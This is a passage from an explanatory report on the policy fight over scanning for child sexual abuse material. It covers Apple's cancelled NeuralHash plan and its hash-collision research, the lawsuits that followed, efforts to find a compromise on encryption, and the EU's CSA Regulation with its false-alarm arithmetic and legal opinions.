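Outsiders could check some of this. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports a search by Brad Dwyer, a computer-vision entrepreneur, through the 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research collection. He found two pairs of different pictures with the same NeuralHash: a nail and a ski, and a hatchet and a worm. He judged this rate plausibly similar to Apple's figure and said the function worked better than he had expected. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, was less satisfied because nobody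 outside Apple knew what was in its 100 million test photos, and NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of image alike.

That second doubt turned out to be well founded, and it undermines the assumption that false matches are independent. Photo libraries are full of near-duplicates, and NeuralHash is supposed to give near-duplicates the same hash. In an extreme case, the 10,000 photos might come in bursts of 30 almost identical shots, with every shot counting towards the threshold. A single falsely matched burst would then be enough. With about 333 bursts, the chance of reaching 30 false matches rises from 4 × 10⁻⁹³ to about 1 in 3,000.

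Nobody's photo library looks quite like that, but faces cause a milder version of the problem. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, point out that a 96-bit hash should produce its first collision (two different pictures with the same hash) after about 2⁴⁸ attempts, or 280 trillion. Using only pictures of human faces, they found several collisions after about 65,000. People photograph the same few faces again and again, so one family's false matches would probably tend to cluster. The threshold would protect a family with clustered false matches less than Apple's calculations implied, so they would depend on the second hash and the human reviewer.

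### Forged matches

The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to cause a match. An early version of NeuralHash was already in iOS 14.3, and on 18 August 2021 a developer extracted it and posted a working copy. Another user produced a collision from it the same day, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). An attacker would need a harmless picture whose hash matches a particular target, which is harder to produce than two arbitrary pictures that collide. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, as Abelson and colleagues describe, anonymous programmers had made several such pictures and released a toolkit for making more.

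Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the one it would use for photos, and pointed to the secret second hash and the human reviewers. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer and one of the plan's best-known critics, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, another security researcher, thought the worst an attacker could do was "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images".

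Weaver seems to have been right about framing a particular person. The attacker would need hashes from the secret list, though anyone who had a known abuse image could compute its hash. The attacker would then have to get more than 30 forged pictures into the victim's iCloud library and past the second hash, and a reviewer would still see that they were harmless. Someone willing to do all that could plant real abuse images instead, which Abelson and colleagues note is already done to harass journalists.

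Forgery is more useful for swamping the reviewers with false alarms. Similar tampering can also hide abuse images from the scanner. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 99.9% of pictures escaped detection by perceptual hashing after researchers made nearly invisible changes to them. Apple's design would therefore have caught mainly careless people, but there may well be many of them, since Facebook's 20 million reports came from people sending abuse material over a service that was widely known to scan for it.

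### Who decides what is on the list

If someone added photographs from a protest to the list, a person who had saved 40 of them would correctly match 40 times. A threshold based on error rates would not help, because it protects only against false matches.

In its security review, Apple assumed that the hashes from a child-safety organisation might include other pictures, by mistake or because a government had forced the organisation to add them. The first defence was the rule about two governments, which mattered more because a US appeals court had treated NCMEC as part of the government. Second, Apple would ship the same operating system worldwide, so that it could not give a special list to one country or one suspect. It would publish a fingerprint of the list, which customers could compare with the one on their own phones, and let outside auditors confirm that the list contained only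 hashes that both organisations had supplied. Finally, Apple's reviewers would report only child abuse. If they saw other pictures, such as photos of a protest, they would send the case to the engineers instead.

*Bugs in our Pockets*, the critique by Abelson and colleagues that appeared that October, credited Apple with a major engineering effort and praised it for publishing the design. The paper argued that each of these safeguards was a company policy that Apple could change or a government could override. Apple might stop applying the two-government rule in a single country. Two friendly governments might also co-operate, for example if Russia and Belarus submitted a joint list. Governments could press for a threshold below 30, or for searches of photos that the customer had never tried to upload, which would be a small change to software already on the phone. Audits would be of limited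 use because the law forbids auditors from seeing the images. Auditors could verify that Apple had combined the lists correctly but would have to take the organisations' word for what the hashes represented.

In its list of questions and answers, Apple wrote of the scanning system, "We will not accede to any government's request to expand it," and said that it had refused such demands before. Abelson and colleagues countered that Apple had moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and, in September 2021, had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian App Store.

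Apple had the stronger argument about secret tampering, because a government that slipped other pictures onto the list would also have had to recruit Apple's reviewers. It had no good answer to an open legal order, because a company that wants to keep selling phones in a country usually ends up obeying that country's law. It is easier to refuse to build something than to refuse to adjust something that already exists, so the plan would have made such an order harder to resist, even if, as its defenders could say, any government could already order Apple to add a scanner because Apple writes the phone's software. When the FBI wanted help in 2016 to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, Apple objected partly because the court was ordering it to write software that did not exist, an objection it could not have made about scanning after 2021.

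### Four weeks in August

The campaign against the plan began within a day. Thousands of people, many of them security and privacy specialists, signed an open letter asking Apple to stop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that even "a thoroughly documented, carefully thought-out and narrowly scoped backdoor" was a backdoor, as Silicon Republic reported. The foundation's petition gathered more than 25,000 signatures. Apple denied that it was building a backdoor (Gurman, *Apple says new feature to find child abuse images doesn't create a backdoor*, 2021). Will Cathcart, who ran WhatsApp, said his service would not adopt the system.

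NCMEC made matters worse for Apple. On the night of the announcement, Marita Rodriguez, an NCMEC executive, sent Apple's staff a thank-you message, which an Apple vice-president shared inside the company. In it, she warned that the coming days would bring "the screeching voices of the minority". The message leaked almost at once. It was a private note to tired colleagues, but some of the people it dismissed had spent their careers protecting vulnerable users, and critics quoted it for weeks as evidence that the plan's supporters would not take objections seriously.

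Some Apple employees also objected to the plan. Reuters reported on 12 August that employees had posted more than 800 messages about it in an internal discussion channel, many of them expressing concern that repressive governments would use the system to look for other material. But in a 2020 message that came out in an unrelated court case, the head of Apple's anti-fraud team had told a colleague that the company's emphasis on privacy had made it the best platform for distributing child sexual abuse material.

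Apple responded by explaining its plan further. Craig Federighi, its head of software, told *The Wall Street Journal* on 13 August that the company was not looking for abuse images on iPhones, only among pictures on their way to iCloud. Galaxus, a Swiss retailer's magazine, replied that the phone did the comparing, which was what people objected to. The security review, published the same day, gave the threshold as 30, a figure Apple had at first declined to disclose. It answered many of the technical questions, but more documents about cryptography could not settle the main worry of Apple's critics, which was what a future government might demand.

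On 19 August more than 90 organisations sent Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, a letter organised by the Center for Democracy & Technology. The signatories included groups from Brazil, India, Mexico, Ghana and Tanzania as well as the United States. Foreign signatures may have done little to help the opponents of EARN IT, who were trying to persuade the US Senate, but Apple sells phones in all these countries. The groups also objected to the Messages feature, which would alert parents if a child under 13 went ahead and viewed or sent a naked picture. They feared that this would expose gay and transgender children to hostile parents.

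On 3 September, just over two weeks before it released iOS 15, Apple announced a delay of some months to "collect input and make improvements". Opponents had halted the plan in four weeks, while opponents of EARN IT were still trying to halt that bill after three years. Apple was an easier target because it could abandon its plan without a vote and had spent years advertising its respect for privacy. Its customers and engineers were the people most likely to care about privacy. The child-safety groups could praise Apple, but they could not hold it to a voluntary promise.

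### The cancellation

In December 2021 Apple released the Messages warnings without the notices to parents. It also quietly removed the photo plan from its child-safety web page. On 7 December 2022 Apple told *Wired* that it had dropped the plan for good. "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data," it said.

On the same day, Apple announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to photos, device backups and most other material in iCloud. Apple cannot see the photos of customers who turn it on, so it cannot scan them even on its own servers. The British government later tried to get round the setting with a secret order.

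This left the child-safety coalition worse off than before August 2021. Some people had seen the original plan as preparation for a bargain in which Apple would check customers' photos for abuse images before encrypting them. Apple never announced such a bargain, but its system would have worked with encrypted storage. In the end customers got the encryption without the check. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on all of Apple's devices and that the company has not disclosed what it does there.

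### The Heat Initiative

In August 2023 Sarah Gardner, who had worked at Thorn, which makes detection tools, wrote to Tim Cook on behalf of a new group called the Heat Initiative. She called the cancellation of Apple's scanning plan disappointing and said the group would campaign publicly for Apple to find, report and remove abuse images in iCloud, and to give users a proper way to report them. Foundations funded the group, which bought advertisements aimed at Apple. It was trying to embarrass the company in front of its customers, the tactic that had worked for the plan's opponents in 2021.

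Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote the company's reply, which *Wired* published. He said Apple had concluded that the system was "not practically possible to implement" without endangering users' privacy and security. He argued that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new ways to steal it, and that scanning for one kind of content would open the door to bulk surveillance and to demands for searches of encrypted messages.

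These were largely the arguments that Abelson and colleagues had made and that Apple had rejected in 2021. Apple's answer then to whether governments could force it to add other pictures had begun with "No". The mathematics had not changed, so Apple had either come to doubt that it could keep refusing governments or decided that its customers doubted it, and it is not clear from the letter which. By then the European Commission had proposed to make scanning compulsory, which gave Apple more reason to worry. The letter was valuable to the civil-liberties coalition because the company that had built the most careful version of client-side scanning was now saying that such scanning could not be done safely.

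### The lawsuits

The cancelled system also gave victims' lawyers an argument against Apple. On 13 August 2024 a class action, *Jane Doe v. Apple, Inc* (2024), accused Apple of knowing that iCloud was a safe haven for offenders and choosing not to use PhotoDNA. That December two women using the pseudonyms Amy and Jessica filed a second suit in the same federal court in California, alleging that images of their abuse as children were still circulating through iCloud. Their lawyers thought 2,680 victims might be eligible to join.

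Amy and Jessica based their case on the 2021 announcement. Apple had developed a tool to find pictures like theirs, said publicly that it worked, and then shelved it. Apple asked the court to dismiss the claim, and by January 2026 the plaintiffs were arguing that its privacy concerns were a pretext, according to Law360's *Amy et al v. Apple Inc*.

Judge Noël Wise dismissed the suit in mid-July 2026 under Section 230. She held that no existing law requires companies to search for abuse material and that it was up to legislators to change that (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026). The dismissal was with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot refile, though their lawyer said they were considering their options. Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reports that Apple had already defeated at least one similar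 class action, and that the judge said the victims "deserve better" and called on both Apple and lawmakers to act.

EARN IT was meant to remove the Section 230 defence. Had it passed, Amy and Jessica could have argued their case on its merits, though they would still have had to persuade a court that failing to scan was unlawful in itself. Instead, their case failed because of Section 230. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the ruling made pending legislation more urgent.

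Apple might have avoided much of this by never announcing the system. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026), calls the U-turn an "embarrassing unforced error". Apple had shown governments and victims that it was willing to scan, so they kept asking it to. Other companies may have concluded that it is safer not to propose a compromise in public. That would be a loss, because Apple's openness let researchers find the flaws before anyone's photos were at risk.

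The remaining suit was filed in February 2026, when the attorney general of West Virginia sued Apple under the state's consumer-protection law (Sellers, 2026, *A West Virginia lawsuit against Apple will remain in West Virginia courts*). The state claims that Apple's business practices and design decisions shield abuse material from detection. This blames Apple's own conduct rather than its users' uploads, which may help the state with Section 230, although Amy and Jessica's lawyers had also complained of design choices. Apple had the case moved to federal court, but by 7 July 2026, a week before the California ruling, it was back in state court, according to *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (Douglas, 2026).

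## Attempts to find common ground, 2019 to 2023

The campaigns over EARN IT and Apple's photo scanning were each about whether to accept or reject a proposal. During the same years, a few people looked for arrangements that both sides might accept, mostly by breaking the argument into smaller parts.

### Stored data and messages in transit

In 2018 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and Princeton University set up a working group on encryption. Denis McDonough, formerly President Obama's chief of staff, led it, according to *Toward a More Constructive Debate on Encryption Policy* (2019), the notice for a public discussion that Carnegie later cancelled. The 21 members included Jim Baker, a former FBI general counsel, and former deputy directors of the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency. They also included Michelle Richardson of the Center for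 Democracy & Technology, which later led a letter against EARN IT, and Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, who went on to co-write *Bugs in our Pockets*. None of the members came from a child-protection organisation.

*Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019), by a Carnegie Endowment group, begins by dismissing two positions as caricatures: that everyone should stop looking for ways into encrypted data, and that police can't protect the public without access to all of it. It then separates data stored on a device from messages in transit.

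The group found no approach to messages in transit that balanced the risks acceptably, and it recommended against any change of policy, at least for now. Modern messaging apps use a separate key for each message, so a thief who gets one key can't use it to read the rest. To give police access, somebody would have to store or link those keys, which would make everyone's messages less secure and create a target for criminals and foreign spies.

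Data stored on a phone looked more promising. A phone could hold a sealed spare key that police could extract only with a warrant and the phone in hand. The group's example was a suspected money launderer who refuses to give up her password. An attacker who broke such a system could open only the phones he had stolen, whereas if a company kept all the spare keys in one place, he might be able to open everybody's.

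Even here the members agreed on little more than a topic for discussion. They disagreed about whether the law should require companies to build in access, and whether police should have to cope with whatever encryption people use. They also disagreed about having the company send a specially made software update to a suspect's phone. Some feared that people would stop installing security updates, and others replied that nobody had shown this. The group endorsed no design, but it agreed on eight tests for judging one. For example, police would need a warrant, and nobody should be able to use the method for mass surveillance.

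Schneier (2019), in *More on Law Enforcement Backdoor Demands*, saw the working group's main contribution as the idea that a way into phones shouldn't also be a way into communications. Techdirt's *Encryption Working Group Releases Paper To 'Move The Conversation Forward'* called the paper useful, if only as something to cite the next time an official talked as if there were no trade-offs.

The eight tests assume that the police already have a suspect. Scanning for abuse material finds suspects by checking everybody, so it would almost certainly fail the test on mass surveillance. Soon afterwards the argument in Congress moved to encrypted messages, which the group had set aside.

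### What companies find useful

Officials who wanted access to messages often said that a company that can't read them can't fight abuse. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) checked this by sending a questionnaire to 58 people connected with more than 50 companies and organisations between April and June 2021. She analysed 13 replies from 11 of those companies and organisations. Their services ranged from Lobste.rs, a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users, to WhatsApp, with 2 billion.

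Her main question was which of three methods each service found most useful for detecting each of 12 kinds of abuse: automated scanning of content, metadata, or user reports. Of these, only scanning requires the company to be able to read messages whenever it likes.

User reports came first for nine of the 12 kinds, including harassment, hate speech, terrorism and self-harm. All three methods tied for spam, and scanning tied with user reports for grooming. CSAM was the only kind for which scanning came first outright, and its lead there was wide. Among the nine of 13 respondents who said their services scanned content, scanning also came first for grooming and for phishing and malware. The tie on grooming may therefore be partly due to the four respondents whose services did not scan.

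Pfefferkorn did not ask for reasons, but two are likely. No tool detects harassment or hate speech as accurately as hash matching detects known CSAM, and people who are harassed have a reason to complain, while offenders exchanging images do not. In Brookings' *Why encryption and online safety go hand in hand*, she concluded that encryption hinders the detection of CSAM more than that of other abuse, and that lawmakers should not design general online-abuse laws around this one exception.

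Pfefferkorn's survey drew only 13 responses, so it can't settle much. She recruited largely through her own contacts, did not define "most useful", and gave Lobste.rs the same weight as WhatsApp. The survey also exposed a weakness in user reporting, the method the companies praised. Of the 12 respondents whose services took reports inside the app, only eight said users could report abuse images that way.

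The survey supported both the civil-liberties coalition's claim that encrypted services can still fight most abuse and the child-safety coalition's claim that these services lose their best tool against CSAM.

### Seven kinds of harm

Levy and Robinson also tried to break the problem down, and Levy had commented on a draft of the Carnegie group's paper. Writing in July 2022, they complained that the debate had fixed on offenders who swap known pictures. They described seven kinds of harm, which call for different responses:

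1. Teenagers willingly send each other nude pictures. This is a crime in Britain, but police can close such a case without criminalising the child, and Levy and Robinson put education first.
2. People pass on an abuse video in outrage or as a joke. One such video led to about 3 million reports to NCMEC. Limits on forwarding and group size, with warnings on the phone, might be enough.
3. Offenders exchange images with each other. Levy and Robinson knew of nothing that detects these as accurately as scanning content.
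4. An offender grooms a child. Software on the child's phone could give a warning.
5. Offenders talk one to one, reassuring each other that their behaviour is normal and sharing tips on avoiding detection.
6. Offenders do the same in groups, which investigators can sometimes infiltrate whether or not the messages are encrypted.
7. Offenders pay to watch and direct live abuse, often in another country. The payments give investigators something to follow.

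Separating harms such as image trading and grooming weakens a standard objection to client-side scanning, that offenders can disable the scanner. Two offenders trading images would disable it, but a groomer can't easily tamper with the software on the child's phone, and the child has no reason to.

In their worked example, a stranger befriends a child on an encrypted service. A language model on the child's phone looks for coaxing or threats and suggests that the child report the chat. If the stranger sends a picture, several servers jointly check it against known abuse images without any of them seeing it. If it matches, the company learns which account sent it but not which image it was, while the child-protection organisations learn which image it was but not who sent it. The conversation then goes automatically to the company's moderators. The child can choose whether to report a suspicious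 chat but has no say over a match. Apple's critics had fought automatic reports of this kind a year earlier.

Levy and Robinson also explained why metadata could not replace content, using the example of a Facebook system that looks for spammers and fake accounts. About 95% of the accounts it flags are abusive, and it finds half of all such accounts. But roughly 5% of Facebook accounts were abusive, and accounts involved in child abuse are far rarer. If they were a hundred times rarer, at 50 in every 100,000 accounts, and the system performed equally well, it would find 25 of them and wrongly flag about 140 innocent people. Some 85% of the accounts it flagged would then be innocent. In Pfefferkorn's survey, eight of the nine services that used metadata against abuse used it to look for CSAM. That is compatible with Levy and Robinson's argument, because metadata can be enough to prompt a moderator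 to look more closely but far too weak to justify a warrant.

### Anderson's reply

Anderson (2022), who also helped write *Bugs in our Pockets*, replied in October with *Chat Control or Child Protection?*. He argued that Levy and Robinson had sorted the crimes as an investigator would, when they should have started with who hurts children. He cited a Canadian survey of 150 people whose abusers had recorded the abuse and put it online. The main abuser was a family member in 82% of cases with several abusers, and a lone abuser was a relative in about half. Anderson wanted money for social workers and local police, and poverty relief. These might well protect more children than any scanner, but they don't remove pictures that are already circulating. He also accepted that scanning occasionally catches a man who is abusing his stepchild.

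Anderson also played down the British figures. He guessed that the arrests and interviews Levy and Robinson had counted for 2021 led to about 750 prosecutions, under 3% of the 27,233 prosecutions for indecent images in 2019. He appears to have based this on the charge rate for all child sexual abuse investigations, about 12%. Image cases probably have a higher charge rate, because the evidence is often on the suspect's own devices, so the 3% is likely too low. His complaint that nobody had published the number of convictions was fair.

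His most effective passage was about software that reads text. His research group had struggled to get error rates much below 5% to 10% using the words alone. People in the EU send and receive about 10 billion messages a day, so if software wrongly flagged one in ten, it would raise a billion false alarms daily, or 625 for each of Europe's 1.6 million police officers. The European Commission had calculated far fewer in an internal paper, because it took 10% of the true alarms instead of 10% of all messages. Even an error rate of 0.001%, which he thought a working system would need, would send moderators 100,000 innocent messages a day.

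This arithmetic is a strong objection to a law that sends every alarm to a moderator or the police, but a weaker one to Levy and Robinson's language model, which would alert only the child. Anderson allowed that an alarm under the user's control "might well be lawful". But if the model judged each message separately and wrongly flagged 5% of them, a teenager who exchanges 200 messages a day would see ten false warnings daily and would soon ignore them all. Levy and Robinson had worried about this too, and about the innocent friend whom the warning implicitly accuses. In the grooming study they relied on, it took between 26 and 161 messages on average to raise an alarm, and the training data came from adults, some pretending to be children.

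Levy and Robinson expected human checks to catch false alarms before they harmed anyone. Anderson answered with the case of a father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software classified the picture as abuse, and Google suspended his accounts. The police cleared him, so the checks worked as far as the criminal law was concerned. But he never got his accounts back, because nobody at Google had a reason to restore them.

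The two papers came closest to agreeing on user reporting. Levy and Robinson thought it "ridiculous" for a large service not to let users report abuse, but passed on the view of the NSPCC, Britain's main children's charity, that it is wrong to leave the job to frightened and embarrassed children. Anderson replied that about half the victims of serious sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate pictures, do try to tell the platform. He thought platforms ignore them because moderators cost money, and that heavy fines would change this. He said child-safety and privacy campaigners could work together on the issue. He also wanted Britain to stop treating possession of an indecent image as a crime regardless of intent, since a 16-year-old who reports an ex-boyfriend for sharing her video confesses to making it. None of these changes would expose two offenders who trade pictures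 and never complain, the case where the companies in Pfefferkorn's survey most needed scanning.

The two sides were furthest apart on rights. Levy and Robinson cited a survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, in which more than 75% rated detecting child abuse as at least as important as their own privacy. Anderson answered that a poll can't waive human rights, and compared the reasoning to the case for torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The comparison is weak because the ban on torture is absolute, whereas the law, as he acknowledges, permits proportionate limits on privacy. His concern that scanning would extend beyond child abuse was better founded. The Online Safety Bill, then before the British Parliament, also covered terrorism. Child-protection bodies in several countries might agree on a list of abuse images, as Levy and Robinson proposed, but no comparable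 body could say what counts as recruiting for terrorism.

### Children's organisations between the camps

Anderson argued that protecting children includes respecting their rights, and some children's organisations had independently reached a similar position. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children rights to both privacy and protection from sexual abuse. A 2023 report by the Child Rights International Network, a London-based campaign group, examined encryption in light of both rights. In Germany, the national child-protection association, the Kinderschutzbund, objected to scanning private chats.

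Children have their own reasons for wanting private messages, such as asking a friend for help with a violent parent. Levy and Robinson warned that letting parents read a child's messages could put some children in more danger. These organisations showed that not everyone who works with children wanted scanning, but the organisations had no plan of their own for detecting known images on encrypted services.

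### Bills already on the table

Few people changed their minds. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, cited Anderson's paper and rejected calls for "nuance", insisting that no system can both scan everyone's messages and preserve the right to privacy. Anderson and Levy did read each other's work, and Anderson thanked Levy for comments on his draft.

One problem was who participated. The Carnegie group had no one to speak for abused children. Levy and Robinson said they had consulted government, police and child-safety charities, but mentioned no privacy groups. The companies, which would have to build and pay for any system, took part mainly by answering Pfefferkorn's survey, many of them anonymously.

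A compromise would also have required major concessions from both sides. Child-safety groups that settled for scanning only for known images would have given up on finding children whose abuse had just begun. Privacy groups that accepted this scanning would have abandoned the rule that nobody searches private messages without suspicion, and would have had few arguments left against a government that wanted to search for something else.

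There was also little time. A draft of EARN IT leaked four months after the Carnegie group published its paper. When Levy and Robinson published theirs, the EU proposal was about two months old and the Online Safety Bill was already in Parliament, so opponents read the two GCHQ officials' paper as an argument for both measures, despite its disclaimers. The paper ended with eleven lines of further work, including trials of real systems and an agreed way to evaluate them, which Levy and Robinson hoped Rephrain, a British research centre, would supply. Rephrain assessed five government-funded prototypes, and Anderson's *Bugs still considered harmful* presented Rephrain's report as the latest round in the argument. Legislators did not wait for the research. In 2023 the European Parliament wrote its own compromise, which limited detection orders to people already under suspicion.

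## The EU proposal and the first campaign against it, 2020 to 2023

The European fight grew out of a change to telecoms law that had nothing to do with child abuse. The confidentiality rules in the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 at first applied only to traditional telecoms services, because the directive took its definition of a communications service from another EU law. The EU replaced that law in 2018, and the new definition, which took effect on 21 December 2020, also covered messaging apps, webmail and internet calls. Until then, a company that scanned private messages on these services had to comply only with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. Afterwards it also needed an exception to the confidentiality rules, and the European Parliament notes that not every member state had passed one.

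The Commission anticipated the problem and proposed a temporary exception in September 2020, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EU privacy laws hamper child abuse detection* (2021). In November, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises the EU institutions on privacy, recommended rejecting it, the law firm Wiggin reports. The Parliament's civil liberties committee approved the exception on 7 December, but the Parliament and the Council failed to agree on a text by the end of the year.

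Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo called the law ambiguous and kept scanning, as did Snap, but Facebook stopped. Most of the 58% fall in reports about the EU came at the start, with reports already down 46% after three weeks (NCMEC, 2022). Facebook had sent more than 90% of the reports that NCMEC received worldwide in 2020, so its decision alone could explain most of the drop.

In all of 2021, NCMEC made 555,831 reports available to EU countries, 47% fewer than in 2020, while its worldwide total rose by 35%. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Voluntary Detection by Online Platforms* notes that the decline continued after the exception took effect. Companies may have been slow to resume scanning, or something besides the law may have reduced the reports.

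The Parliament and the Council announced a deal on 29 April 2021, and the interim regulation applied from 2 August, just over seven months after the gap opened. It lifted two articles of the ePrivacy Directive for companies that chose to search for child abuse. They had to use the least intrusive technology available, scan text only for patterns that pointed to abuse, and delete data on suspected cases within 12 months, conditions the Parliament kept when it renewed the law in 2026. The EDPS still objected that the regulation did not specify which of the GDPR's legal grounds companies could rely on.

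The regulation was due to expire on 3 August 2024. That deadline put pressure on everyone negotiating the permanent law, because the child-safety groups could now cite a measured fall in reports as the consequence of missing it.

### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Laying down rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2022), the proposal for the CSA Regulation, would have replaced the companies' choice with a duty. Ylva Johansson, the Swedish commissioner for home affairs, presented it on 11 May 2022. Every messaging service, and every service that stores or shares users' files, would have to assess how likely offenders were to use it for abuse, reduce that risk, for example with age checks or parental controls, and report to a national authority. App stores would have to keep children away from apps with a significant risk of grooming.

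If a significant risk remained, the national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The court or body would need to find evidence that people used the service for abuse "to an appreciable extent", beyond isolated cases, and weigh the benefits of an order against the harm to other users. An order could last up to 24 months for images and 12 months for grooming. The company could choose its own detection technology. A new EU Centre, based alongside Europol, would supply the hashes and other indicators, offer free detection software, and remove obvious false alarms before passing reports to the police.

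The Commission gave two practical reasons for making scanning compulsory: a handful of companies sent most of the reports, and member states had begun to write conflicting laws. It also argued that legislators, not companies, should decide on an intrusion this serious. This argument is better than the proposal's opponents usually acknowledged, because under voluntary scanning a few American companies decide whether to search Europeans' messages, as Facebook had just done when it stopped scanning.

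The scope of the duty caused more trouble. The Commission had compared five options, three of which made detection compulsory. The narrowest of these covered only known abuse images, the next added new images, and the widest added grooming. The Commission chose the widest, arguing that a known image might be years old and finding it would do little for a child whose abuse was still going on. That is true, but detecting new images and grooming meant relying on classifiers. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the evidence behind proposals, rejected the first version of the impact assessment and approved a later one only with reservations.

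The text called end-to-end encryption "an important tool" and left companies free to use it. But the duty to detect applied whatever technology a service used, so a company that could not read its users' messages would have had to find some other way to search them, such as scanning on the phone. Johansson described this as technological neutrality, but an encrypted service would have had to change its design to comply, while an unencrypted one could have carried on much as before.

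### The false-alarm calculation

Much of the campaign against the proposal relied on the argument that even an accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms, because illegal images are rare. Suppose that people send 1 billion images a day over the services that have received detection orders, and that one in a million, or 1,000, is illegal. A classifier that catches 90% of the illegal images finds 900. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the legal images, it raises about 1 million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct.

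The share of correct alarms is 0.9p / (0.9p + f(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of images that are illegal and f is the false-alarm rate. With p fixed at one in a million, the result depends on f:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 900 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 900 | 0.09% |
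| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.02 | 900 at most | over 99.99% |

The last row uses the estimated false-positive rate for PhotoDNA, at which hash matching would flag one innocent picture every 50 days. It would also miss every new image, so if half of the illegal images were new, it would find about 450. The calculation is therefore an objection to classifiers, and has little force against an order limited to known images.

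Supporters could reply that one illegal image in a million is too low an estimate, because courts would issue orders only for services that offenders used heavily. If one image in 1,000 were illegal, the same classifier would find 900,000 of them a day, and 47% of its alarms would be correct. But it would still flag almost a million innocent images a day.

The Commission relied on Microsoft's figure of 88% accuracy for its grooming tool. This meant that reviewers confirmed 88 of every 100 conversations the tool flagged, so the figure belongs in the last column of the table, not the first. To match it in the example above, a classifier could raise only about 120 false alarms in a billion images. Microsoft's tool may have come close to that, or the company may have set its threshold high and missed a lot of grooming. The 88% doesn't show which, because it leaves out conversations the tool failed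 to flag.

Human reviewers would stop most false alarms before they reached the police. At ten seconds per picture, about 350 people working eight-hour days could check a million images a day. The loss of privacy is a bigger problem than the workload, since strangers would be looking at a million innocent private pictures every day. Many would presumably be family photos, or nude pictures that adults had sent each other.

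Police data measure something different, because officers see only what companies have decided to report. A spokesperson for the Swiss Federal Police told the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* that the force had received around 9,000 reports in a year and that just under 10% were "criminally relevant". Switzerland is outside the EU, but its police also receive reports from NCMEC, and the figure spread widely. In response, NCMEC's analysts checked every image and video in the reports they had made available to the Swiss police for 2020. They counted only pictures of children before puberty, or of older children who had been identified, and concluded that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic abuse material. Many of the other reports involved suspected grooming or pictures in which the child's age was uncertain. NCMEC said that the Swiss police had not answered its questions.

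Both figures could be right. NCMEC looked at whether a picture showed abuse, while the police were presumably judging whether a report gave them a case under Swiss law. A picture can show abuse even if the report contains nothing that identifies the sender. Both figures are far better than the one in 1,100 in the worked example, as expected, because companies had already filtered the reports. Neither can show how classifiers would perform under compulsory scanning of new images and text.

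### The legal opinions

The EU's data-protection authorities responded to the proposal within three months. In *Joint Opinion 4/2022* (2022), the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, called child sexual abuse a particularly serious and heinous crime but warned that the plan presented "serious risks for fundamental rights".

The Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2023) did more damage because it came from lawyers working for the institution that represents the governments. They wrote it in April 2023 for the officials negotiating the text, and it leaked despite being confidential. The lawyers examined only orders covering private messages, and tested them against the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. A law may limit a Charter right only if it defines the limit clearly, leaves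 the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. The lawyers found a serious risk that the orders would fail all three tests.

The lawyers objected that the proposal was unclear because it left the most important decisions to others. It required "sufficiently reliable" technology without giving an acceptable error rate, and referred to "significant risk" without giving a threshold. The EU Centre would write the indicators later. Companies would also need to know which users were children before they could look for grooming, but the proposal did not specify how to find out. The lawyers could think of only three ways: profile everybody, analyse their faces or voices, or require digital identification.

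They relied on the EU Court of Justice's 2015 *Schrems* ruling, which held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. No purpose, however important, can justify such a law.

The proportionality argument was based on a comparison between detection orders and a French law that the Court had considered in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). That law made telecoms companies run automated checks on everybody's traffic and location data. The Court allowed such checks only against a genuine and serious threat to national security, and only for a limited time. Detection orders would search the content of messages, which is more sensitive than traffic data, and their purpose would be to fight crime, which the Court ranks below national security, however serious the crime. On this argument, the Court was therefore unlikely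 to accept them.

The Commission's main defence was that each order would be targeted, because it would name one service. The lawyers replied that such an order linked the crime to a service and not to the people using it. Everybody on the service would have their messages searched, whether or not anything connected them to abuse. An order would also drive offenders to other services, so authorities would need more orders, until the orders covered nearly every service. Encrypted services would have to abandon their encryption, build a back door or scan messages on users' phones.

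In May 2023 European Commission staff answered that the proposal would allow courts to issue orders but not require them to. The proposal's preamble also allowed a court to limit an order to part of a service, or to particular groups of users, where this would not make the order less effective. These were real safeguards, but they depended on courts choosing to use them, and a court that wanted an effective order would have had a reason not to. *Fundamental rights assessment of the framework for detection orders*, a study from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, concluded from the case law that indiscriminate analysis of confidential messages affects the essence of privacy rights.

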